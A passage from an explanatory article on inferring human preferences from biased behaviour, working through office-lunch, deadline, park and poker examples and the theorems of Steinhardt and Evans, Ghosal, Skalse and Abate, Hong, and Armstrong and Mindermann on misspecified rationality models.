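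| Buns observed | Probability given to the truth | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.89 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 4.40 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 7.22 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 14.43 |

A learner that accounted for the short-sightedness would stay at 50 per cent, because this worker would buy the bun whether the soup was worth 3 or 1. A learner that ignored the purchases would also stay at 50 per cent. The mistaken learner does worse than both. If it controlled a robot that brought lunch to the worker's desk, the robot would bring a bun, although the worker would prefer soup if neither required a walk.

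Random errors don't build up in this way. A worker who really was Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and didn't discount the future, would buy about 27 buns and 73 bowls of soup in 100 days. Each bowl would be evidence that the soup was worth more, and each bun would be equally strong evidence against it, so the learner would soon be almost certain of the truth.

Letting the learner estimate β from the same purchases would not fix the problem, because ten identical choices suggest a careful chooser. If the learner initially considered β equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 5, then after ten buns it would be 95 per cent sure that β was 5 and would give the truth a probability of 0.06 per cent.

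### Alice's deadline

The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans warned about this problem in 2017, using the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working on it lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward that the learner has to infer. Because the reward shrinks very slightly with each day of delay, a perfect planner would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day.

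Hyperbolic discounting can explain the delay. Suppose finishing is worth 2.5 to Alice, the reward arrives the day after the work, and she discounts like the naïve gym member. She values working today at −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison every day until the last, when the only alternative is not finishing.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on this problem. One assumed that Alice planned perfectly apart from random errors, and estimated how error-prone she was. After Alice had waited six days, this learner was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it could fit her whole sequence of actions only with a high rate of random errors. The other learner allowed for the possibility that Alice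 discounted hyperbolically, and it never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

The first learner would have been most dangerous on the sixth day, when it might have cancelled the task on her behalf. Many learners would have no data from the ninth day. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet services usually have brief records of many people rather than a long record of each one.

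Besides short-sightedness, a learner can overlook false beliefs and forgetfulness. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting may conclude that they enjoy resetting them.

### Why more data may not help

Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, distinguishes this kind of error from overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in a small dataset. More data reduce overfitting. But if someone fits a straight line to curved data, the slope depends on which part of the curve the data come from, and more data from the same part only make the wrong line more precise.

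Accurate predictions don't show that the learner has inferred the right preferences either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that this person enjoys the work predicts correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A learner that infers the goal but gets some details of the plan wrong might do worse, so choosing the more accurate learner could mean choosing the one that is wrong about what the person wants. The mistake would become obvious only if a shortcut to the goal appeared and the person took it.

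One objection is that a learner that understood the goal would also predict the details of the work better. Steinhardt and Evans reply that a more realistic model doesn't always predict better. For example, linguists describe sentences as having a tree structure, but the language models that best predicted the next word treated text as a simple sequence.

Steinhardt suggests judging inferred preferences by how well they predict behaviour in many different situations, including ones that haven't occurred. This would work in the lunch example, because the worker would take the soup if someone put a bun and a bowl of soup on the desk. But a learner rarely has data from all the situations that matter, and some biases appear in every situation. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked became available, perhaps because he is sure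 he would start again. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many situations, but it may still be false.

### Tests with simulated people

Chan and colleagues tested a learner that wrongly assumed all the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, although they had the same biases as before. In the random environments, this could leave the learner with a higher log loss than if it had kept its prior. The effect of using the wrong model was also far larger than the differences between biases when the learner modelled each one correctly. The wrong model caused a large loss in the driving simulation too.

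On the icy grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward without considering a more distant one. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the nearby reward was worth at least nearly as much as the distant one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore wrongly infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

In the same experiments, an approximate model of the person's bias was often good enough to avoid most of the damage. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. Chan and colleagues also tested learners that assumed the wrong one of their two versions of short-sightedness. Whichever version the person had, these learners did better than one that used the Boltzmann model.

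In the lunch example, a learner that assumes no random errors and any discount factor below two-thirds will predict that the worker chooses a bun whether the soup is worth 3 or 1. Seeing the worker choose a bun therefore doesn't lead it to rule out the soup's true value of 3, even if its assumed discount factor differs from the true one, 0.5. If it assumes a factor above two-thirds, it predicts that the worker will fetch soup worth 3, so a single bun choice makes it wrongly rule out that value.

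However, avoiding damage is easier than gaining information. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a learner needs a precise model of a bias to learn more from biased choices than from perfect ones. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a nearly correct model can produce arbitrarily large errors unless the person's behaviour meets certain conditions.

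### Fitting the error rate to the person

The strongest defense of the Boltzmann model is that these tests used it badly. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue that a learner should measure β separately for each kind of feedback instead of assuming it. Someone may be bad at steering a robot but good at saying which of two routes is better.

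The learner begins with a calibration stage, in which the experimenters tell the person which reward function to pursue and the learner finds the β that best explains the resulting choices. It then uses that β to infer an unknown reward function. The learner can recognise a mistake during calibration, which it could not do if it estimated β and the preferences from the same choices.

In the lunch example, the experimenters could set up a game in which the bun scores 2 points and the soup 3. The short-sighted worker takes the bun every time. No positive β fits this behaviour better than β = 0, so the learner treats the worker's choices as random. It ignores them and stays at 50 per cent, even though it has not identified the bias that distorts them.

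The result depends on the game. If the soup scored 5 points, the worker would value it at 2.5 and fetch it every time. The learner would infer that the worker never makes mistakes, so after the first real bun it would be certain that the soup was worth less. With equal numbers of both games, the best-fitting β is about 0.45. After ten buns, the learner would give the truth a probability of 1 per cent rather than 0.005 per cent, but it would still grow more certain of the wrong answer with each bun.

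Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 100 squares in four colours. The learner had to infer how much a simulated person, who had a bias and also made random errors, valued each colour. It saw 20 pieces of feedback during calibration and five more when inferring the preferences. The main measure was regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that is lost by acting on the inferred preferences. A regret of 0 is the best possible, and 1 is no better than acting at random.

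For demonstrations by someone who was both short-sighted and prone to judge an experience by its best moment, the average results were as follows.

| What the learner assumed | Regret |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 | 0.37 |
| Boltzmann-rational with fitted β | 0.11 |
| The true biases | 0.05 |

Fitting β therefore removed about four-fifths of the extra regret caused by the wrong model, although these averages have standard errors of around 0.1. It also helped when the person had only one of these biases. It didn't help with optimism, and in many tests a learner that knew the true bias did much better.

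Ghosal and colleagues found two reasons for the failure with optimism. The best β varied widely from one reward function to another, so a value measured in calibration was often wrong later. When the optimism was extreme, no combination of β and reward function reproduced the behaviour well. With extreme short-sightedness (γ = 0.1), the Boltzmann model did fit the behaviour closely, but about equally well under every reward function, so the learner couldn't tell which was right.

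They also ran a study in which seven people each pursued five reward functions in turn, giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. They made the demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls and running the game at six steps a second. Fitting β significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest benefit came when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because knowing that someone demonstrates badly is a reason to ask them for comparisons instead.

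This is evidence that fitting β works with real people's mistakes, but the study was small and its participants had to hurry. Many of their errors may have been ordinary slips, which the Boltzmann model describes well. The experimenters also gave them their goals. Calibration is harder in everyday life, where nobody can give a person new preferences to act on. Ghosal and colleagues caution against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational.

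### The danger of overestimating rationality

A learner that can't measure β accurately should guess too low rather than too high. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person makes a mistake that lowers their reward by d, the probability of that choice under their true reward function is at most exp(−βd). For a mistake that lowers reward by 1, this limit is 37 per cent if the learner assumes β = 1, but 0.005 per cent if β = 10. At the higher setting, one mistake can be enough to make the learner reject the true reward function.

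Guessing too low a β makes the learner slower to draw conclusions. In the simulations, this barely increased regret but made the estimated values less accurate. When the simulated people were short-sighted, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those with a fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

This weakens the view that the Boltzmann model itself caused all the damage Chan and colleagues found in their tests. Their learner always assumed β = 10, and that high value may have caused some of the damage. A learner that set β to 0 would keep its prior, so it could never do worse than the prior, but it would also learn nothing. A learner with an approximate model of the bias might still gain information.

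In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested the advice to guess β low, using a different inference method. They simulated people with four levels of β, from nearly random to nearly perfect, and tried every pairing of a person's true β with the β the learner assumed. With little data, the learner predicted the best actions most accurately when it assumed a β below the true one. With 15 demonstrations, getting β right mattered more, but a slight underestimate still seemed safer than an overestimate. The simulated people were all Boltzmann-rational, so the test supports the advice about β but doesn't show how well it works for systematic biases.

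### Habits in real play

Records of real people suggest that errors are often consistent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, even though route B is shorter. An observer who knows that this person wants a short walk and uses the Boltzmann model will still predict route B on the fifth day, because the model treats each day's error as independent.

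Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative assumes that people choose a whole policy and keep to it, with better policies more likely than worse ones. If someone has taken route A four days in a row, it predicts route A again. They compared the two models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann model predicted players' next moves no better than random guessing. Their model did nearly as well as one trained on a separate set of human games, although it learned only from the current game.

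Consistency also changes how much evidence a repeated choice provides. If the office worker made one Boltzmann-rational choice of a lunch habit and then kept to it, ten buns would be no more evidence than one. A learner that assumed this would give the truth a probability of 27 per cent instead of 0.005 per cent. It would still favour the wrong answer, but it would not become more certain every day.

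Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can rely on it to infer the reward from behaviour. But they tested only prediction and collaboration, not reward inference. In a cooking game, a model can predict the players' individual steps poorly and still correctly infer that they want to deliver soup.

### When most of the feedback is biased

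In one test on language models, no single positive β would help. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses questions designed to provoke biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, each with a biased and an unbiased answer. Simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these preferences, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Training with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 reduced this to less than 2 per cent in every case.

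Changing β made no difference because it only rescales the fitted scores. If 75 per cent of votes favour the biased answer, that answer gets the higher score whatever positive β the learner assumes. Calibrating β against known correct answers would have set it to 0 for these annotators, which would have prevented the damage, but only by discarding their votes.

The paper's own method sets β separately for each comparison. A second language model estimates how likely the chosen answer is to reflect a bias, and votes that are more likely to be biased receive less weight. With the same annotators, the trained model gave the unbiased answer 67.6 per cent of the time.

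The method depends on recognising the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the second model detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it detected less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The second model also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct its judgements. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model's ability to spot the better answer, rather than from what the annotators revealed about their preferences.

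## Whether small errors in the model of behaviour cause large errors in the preferences

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how far a small mistake in the model can distort the preferences a learner infers. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that a roughly correct model is often good enough. Two sets of theorems give different answers, but both can be true because they make different assumptions about what people might want and how to count errors. The first shows that any mistake in the assumed discount factor, however small, can lead a learner to infer preferences unrelated to the true ones. The second shows that the error in the inferred preferences stays in proportion to the error in the model.

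### A definition of robustness

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate studied when a learner with the wrong model of behaviour would still infer the right preferences. They counted any difference that mattered between the inferred and true preferences as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they allowed the inferred preferences to be slightly wrong.

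Call the assumed model f and the true one g. Each turns a reward function into a policy. A person with the reward function R₂ follows the policy g(R₂), and a learner with unlimited data settles on some R₁ that would produce the same policy under its own model:

f(R₁) = g(R₂)

The assumed model is ε-robust to the true one if R₁ and R₂ are never more than ε apart, whatever the person's preferences. Skalse and Abate also require that the assumed model can explain every policy people actually follow, and that it gives an error of at most ε when it is correct.

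One measure of the distance between two reward functions is how differently they rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the inferred reward function is close to the person's true one, a learner that acts on it loses little of what the person could have gained.

### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

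A learner that assumes perfect choice can't meet this standard for small values of ε, because even a perfect chooser's behaviour usually leaves part of the ranking unknown. Skalse and Abate also tried a weaker standard that requires the learner to identify only the best policies, but a learner that assumes perfect choice still can't tolerate any error in its model of behaviour. For example, it might expect a customer who likes A and B equally to order both. If the customer always orders A out of habit, the learner will wrongly conclude that the customer prefers A.

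The Boltzmann model does better because, under the weaker standard, it tolerates any pattern of choice in which the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A café customer who orders their favourite, A, more often than anything else meets this condition even if their errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. The short-sighted office worker doesn't meet it, because they buy a bun although soup is worth more to them.

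If the learner must recover the whole ranking of policies exactly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β, because a wrong β just rescales the inferred rewards.

This doesn't conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' advice not to overestimate β, because a wrong β is harmless only if the learner has plenty of data, the person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner is free to rescale the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the last condition explicit by requiring the rescaled reward to stay within the limits that the learner allows. If the learner's value for the bun is fixed at 2, and its value for the soup must be 3 or 1, it can't double both values to make up for a wrong β.

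If small errors are acceptable, the Boltzmann model also tolerates some biases. Skalse and Abate prove that these are exactly the biases that always make a person behave like a Boltzmann-rational person with slightly different preferences. Someone with a slightly mistaken idea of their goal fits this description. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the reward inferred from such a person carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own idea of the goal does, apart from the usual error from limited data.

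### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

Assuming the wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose someone leaving work can go straight home or stop at a park on the way. They enjoy the park and have a discount factor of 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.90. The table shows two reward functions the learner might infer from their visits to the park.

| | Enjoys the park | Loves coming home from the park |
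|---|---|---|
| Going to the park | 1 | −179 |
| Going home from the park | 0 | 200 |
| Going straight home | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of the park at γ = 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of the park at γ = 0.89 | 1 | −1 |

At γ = 0.90, both reward functions make the detour better by 1, so the learner can't tell them apart even if the person makes random errors. At the person's true discount factor, the second reward function makes the detour worse by 1, so a learner that chooses that function gets the person's preference backwards.

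The second reward function comes from applying potential shaping to the first, with a potential of Φ = −200 for the park. Shaping adds γ₁Φ to the reward for entering the park, where γ₁ is the learner's discount factor, and subtracts Φ from the reward for leaving it one step later. For someone whose discount factor is γ₂, the value of the detour changes by

γ₁Φ − γ₂Φ = (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ

If the two discount factors are equal, this is zero and the shaping has no effect. If they differ at all, the change can be as large as we like, because nothing limits Φ.

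Skalse and Abate use an environment like this one to explain a theorem about every model of behaviour in which shaping makes no difference to what people do, including perfect and Boltzmann-rational choice. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no such model can guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, which is roughly the distance between two unrelated reward functions. The only exceptions are environments where actions don't affect what happens next. In an earlier paper, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to nearly correct preferences.

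They prove the same for the transition probabilities, which describe how actions lead to new states. In a version of their example, someone walks on ice. A step to the right takes them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Under both, moves to the left have the opposite rewards. A step to the right is worth 1 on average under either function, so the person behaves the same. But without ice, they would go right under the first function and left under the second.

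A learner can make this mistake if its model of the ice is wrong, or if its model of the ice is right but its model of the person leaves out the fact that they have misjudged it.

### People who barely care

Skalse and Abate prove another theorem about small errors of any kind in the observed policy. In every model where behaviour changes continuously with the rewards, such errors can lead the learner to infer a reversed ranking, which Skalse and Abate count as the largest possible error. For example, at β = 1, a customer who values A at 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time, while a customer who values B at 0.01 more chooses A 49.75 per cent of the time. A bias that shifts choices by half a percentage point can therefore make the learner confuse the two customers.

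The error does little harm to a customer who hardly cares which dish they get. Skalse and Abate accept that such weak preferences may be unlikely, but they show that ruling out reward functions with very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because shaping can add large rewards that cancel out over time and leave the person just as indifferent. The learner would have to assume instead that the person cares appreciably about the outcome of at least some choices.

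### A tiny bias aimed at the data

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also prove that a nearly correct model can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. They measure a model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each choice's true probability to the probability the model gives it, averaged over the choices the person makes. It is zero if the model is exactly right.

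One example of a large error can be described with a lamp that a person can set to any brightness from 0 to 1. A preference parameter θ near 0 means they like dim light, and one near 1 means they like bright light. The learner assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, sees the person choose a brightness of 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But if this person's θ is below 0.001, a strange bias makes them about a billion times as likely as the Boltzmann model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny interval around 1. The true θ could therefore be close to 0.

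If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, someone with this bias chooses a setting inside it less than once in a million times. The bias barely changes their overall behaviour, so the divergence is tiny. The learner goes wrong only because the one choice it saw fell in that interval. Hong and colleagues show how to construct such a bias for any dataset in any environment with continuous actions. They consider such a bias unlikely in practice because it has to affect exactly the choices in the data.

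### When errors stay in proportion

Ordinary biases need not have such large effects. Suppose the office worker has a discount factor of 0.5 and also makes random errors, with β = 1, so they choose the bun 62 per cent of the time. The learner knows β and that the bun is worth 2, and has to infer the value of the soup, which is 3.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred value of the soup |
|---|---|
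| 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.55 | 2.73 |
| 0.60 | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 1.88 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 |

A small mistake in the discount factor causes a small mistake in the value. The learner wrongly ranks the soup below the bun only if it assumes a discount factor above 0.75. Random errors help because, without them, a slight change in the discount factor around two-thirds could make the learner rule out the truth.

Hong and colleagues prove a general result of this kind:

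average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters, given their true preferences. The number c measures how sharply the model's fit to the data worsens as the reward parameters move away from their best values.

Suppose the learner has unlimited data and chooses the parameters that give the observed choices the highest average log probability. No parameters can fit better than the person's true choice probabilities, so the true parameters fall short of the best fit by at most the divergence. If the average log probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c, parameters at a distance e from the best fit fall short of it by at least ce²/2. The error e can therefore be large only if the divergence is large or c is small.

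For the office worker, an assumed discount factor of 0.55 produces a divergence of about 0.0027. If the learner considers values for the soup from 0 to 10, c is about 0.0086, and the theorem limits the error to 0.79. The actual error is 0.27. If the learner considers values up to 20, c drops to about 0.00004 and the limit rises to 12, although the actual error is still 0.27. The limit rises because someone who valued the soup that highly would choose the bun too rarely to reveal much.

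### Chocolate, vanilla and log-concavity

The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere as the reward parameters change. In Hong and colleagues' example, if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. More generally, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it shouldn't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further.

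This can fail in simple planning problems. Suppose going up leads to a choice between one reward worth θ and another worth 10 − θ, while going another way leads to a reward worth 6. Going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who usually goes up might therefore have a low θ or a high one, and a slight bias could make the wrong one fit better. Hong and colleagues give a similar example on a grid of nine squares. The problem can arise without any unusual psychology, as long as an action leads to more than one kind of reward.

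Taken literally, the condition also fails whenever the unknown preference doesn't affect what the person does. This failure matters less, because the reasoning above requires the curvature only on average over the observed choices.

### Tests on a grid and in a landing game

Hong and colleagues tested whether small errors in the model of behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward under more natural biases. In the first tests, a simulated person crossed a grid of 32 squares towards a goal worth 3. They could also settle for a nearer square worth 1, and had to avoid lava. They moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The learner knew everything except the goal's value, and considered 64 possible values between 1 and 4.

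Some of these simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal when the nearer square was the safer choice. Others were short-sighted and preferred the nearer square. The learner modelled them all as Boltzmann-rational planners with accurate beliefs and the right discount factor. On all three grids, the error in the inferred value was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

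Hong and colleagues also prove limits on the divergence that these two biases can cause. For short-sightedness, the limit is

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount factors / [ (1 − γ) × (1 − γ′) ]

where γ and γ′ are the assumed and true discount factors. Someone on the grid has five actions, and the goal could be worth up to 4. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the true one is 0.97, the formula limits the divergence to about 670. This is no help, because the error in the goal's value can't exceed 3 anyway. The evidence that the learner does well on these grids therefore comes from the simulations, not the formula.

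The other tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. Simulated players misjudged the power of their sideways engines or had not finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern as on the grids.

For the last test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models, starting with near-perfect play and mixing in more of the imitation each time. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model came closer to the imitated behaviour, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred position.

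This is some evidence that the hopeful result applies to real biases, but the learner had only one number to infer in each of these tests. In the test based on human play, every model was a blend of near-perfect play and the correct model. A researcher's theory of human behaviour could be wrong in ways that no such blend would be.

### Why the theorems are compatible

The disagreement depends mostly on which reward functions the learner considers. In the park example, a learner that knows going home is worth 0 by either route has to infer only the value of the park. It gets the right answer, 1, whatever discount factor it assumes. If a learner doesn't know this but knows that no reward is larger than 10, a discount factor that is wrong by 0.01 can make it misjudge the advantage of the detour by at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse a preference of 1. A discount factor that is wrong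 by 0.2 could make it misjudge the advantage by as much as 2, which is enough to reverse the preference. If rewards can be any size, even an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can reverse it.

Hong and colleagues assume that rewards have a maximum size, and their upper bound on the divergence grows in proportion to that maximum. Skalse and Abate's theorems on the discount factor and transition probabilities allow rewards of any size. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows why a limit on rewards matters in a related problem, in which a learner chooses a policy for a new environment by judging each policy under the worst reward function that fits the demonstrator's behaviour. Without a limit, every policy can be infinitely bad in the worst case, so the learner has no basis for choosing one.

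The two sides also count failures differently. A model fails Skalse and Abate's test if it gives a badly wrong result for one reward function, even if it works for almost all others. Hong and colleagues average the error over the data that a person with particular preferences would produce. Skalse and Abate's definition also allows a less demanding test. Suppose a set of plausible reward functions has a 95 per cent chance of including the true one. If the model is robust within that set, a learner that chooses from the set will be approximately right at least 95 per cent of the time.

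Another difference is that Hong and colleagues assume only one set of reward parameters fits the data best, whereas many reward functions fit equally well in Skalse and Abate's theorems. This ambiguity is harmless when those reward functions all lead to the same choices, but a mistake about the discount factor makes them lead to different ones. For example, the two explanations for visiting the park lead to the same choices at γ = 0.90 but not at γ = 0.89.

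Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best fit, which real data rarely provide, and for not making clear how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring errors by the numerical distance between rewards. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing any decisions, while a tiny change in rewards can reverse the preference of someone who is almost indifferent. Their own measure avoids both problems, but it gives the reversal of a trivial preference the same weight as the reversal of a strong one.

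### Which assumptions suit real applications

The hopeful assumptions suit a problem with a few well-understood unknowns. If a car company wants to know how drivers trade speed against comfort, it can list the relevant features, limit the range of their weights and observe enough different situations to separate them. A slightly wrong model of the driver should then cause only a slight error in the weights. But the list has to include everything drivers care about. If they care about scenery and the list omits it, the learner may attribute their detours to something else, and neither side's theorems limit the resulting error.

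The pessimistic results are more relevant when the learner uses a flexible reward function, such as a large neural network, to explain long sequences of decisions. Many reward functions will then fit the same behaviour, and the learner may have no good basis for ruling out the misleading ones. The results about discounting don't apply to someone who compares two finished pieces of text, because that choice involves no delay.

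In practice, the error in the discount factor may also be much larger than 0.01. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely. An error of 0.1 or 0.2 can matter even when rewards are limited, especially over many steps.

Researchers can run the inference with several plausible discount factors and check whether the recommended action changes. In the office worker's case, this would show that the preference for soup depends on assuming a discount factor below 0.75. But the check can't reveal a problem that the learner's other assumptions hide. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their guarantee when log-concavity fails could make a catastrophic mistake without knowing it. Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred reward functions carefully, combining behaviour with other kinds of data, and designing systems to act cautiously in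 case the inferred reward is wrong.

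## Whether behaviour alone can separate preferences from biases

Every result so far depends on the learner having a roughly correct model of how the person chooses. A learner that tries to infer this model from behaviour has to separate how the person chooses from what they want, since behaviour depends on both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behavioural data can do this without further assumptions.

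### Every preference fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer that knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so it can predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching. The observer looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce this policy.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the same policy whatever the rewards are.

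The office worker can buy a bun or walk to the canteen for soup, and buys the bun. Five explanations fit this choice equally well.

| Explanation | Value of bun | Value of soup | How the worker chooses | Better lunch to bring to their desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 2 | 3 | Halves the soup's value because it comes later, then takes the higher value | Soup |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Buys the bun whatever the values are | Either |
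| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher immediate reward | Bun |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower immediate reward | Soup |
| Short-sighted, reversed | −2 | −3 | Halves the soup's value because it comes later, then takes the lower value | Bun |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. In the greedy explanation, the worker gets reward for doing whatever they do. The anti-greedy explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, so the two reversals cancel out.

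Watching the worker in new situations would not show which explanation is right. If both lunches were on the desk, the worker would take the soup, but the reversed explanation also predicts this, since −3 is lower than −2. The indifferent planner would do the same if given an extra instruction to take the soup in that case. This problem is therefore worse than the ambiguity in optimal behaviour, much of which an observer can remove by watching the person in enough different environments.

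### How badly a helper could do

If every reward function remains possible, a helper can do little to limit the harm it might cause. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. Regret here is the value the helper loses by not acting in the best way.

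Suppose a helper knows only that the bun and the soup are each worth between −1 and 1 to the worker. The largest possible regret is 2, from bringing a lunch worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A helper that always brings soup can have a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an average regret of at most 1, and no other rule has a lower worst case, because a helper that does well under one reward function does badly under its negative.

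This is a worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones. A helper that assigned most of its probability to sensible preferences could expect to do much better, but it would need information about which preferences were sensible.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

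Any explanation of a policy has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The degenerate explanations add very little to that description. The greedy one, for example, adds only an instruction to give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and another to take the action with the highest reward. All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanation.

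A realistic explanation of human behaviour seems to need more detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then influenced how much they would pay for goods. The explanation would have to specify how strong this bias is for each person and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree, such as which choices count as irrational.

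Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, and their case that an observer would believe a degenerate explanation depends on this. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. If the true explanation were the shortest, and a degenerate one were 20 bits longer, the observer would favour the true one by about a million to one. The proof that degenerate explanations are nearly the simplest is therefore not enough to show that the observer would believe them.

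The reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. It replaces "higher" with "lower" and changes the sign of every reward, which need not make the program noticeably longer. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the worker wants soup or wants to avoid it. Hardly anyone would take the reversed explanation seriously, but the belief that people generally pursue what they want can't come from the length of the program.

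How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language used to write it. Someone could design a language in which the character "0" stood for the true explanation and every other explanation took millions of characters. Translating between two given languages adds at most a fixed length, but there is no limit on how large that length can be. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a planner take only a short program. The result would not apply to a language that strongly favoured the true explanation, but choosing a language for that reason would require already knowing which explanation is true.

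Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it wouldn't exclude a mixture that used the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in others.

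### Assumptions from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. One possible assumption is that people are close to rational, and Shah and colleagues have built it into learning algorithms.

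Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no facts about what is imply what ought to be. The comparison fits best if the reward function describes what a helper ought to pursue. If it describes the person's psychology, facts other than behaviour might help identify it.

In the paper's poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches the bet and the players show their cards. She might want to win the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold that pair. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites.

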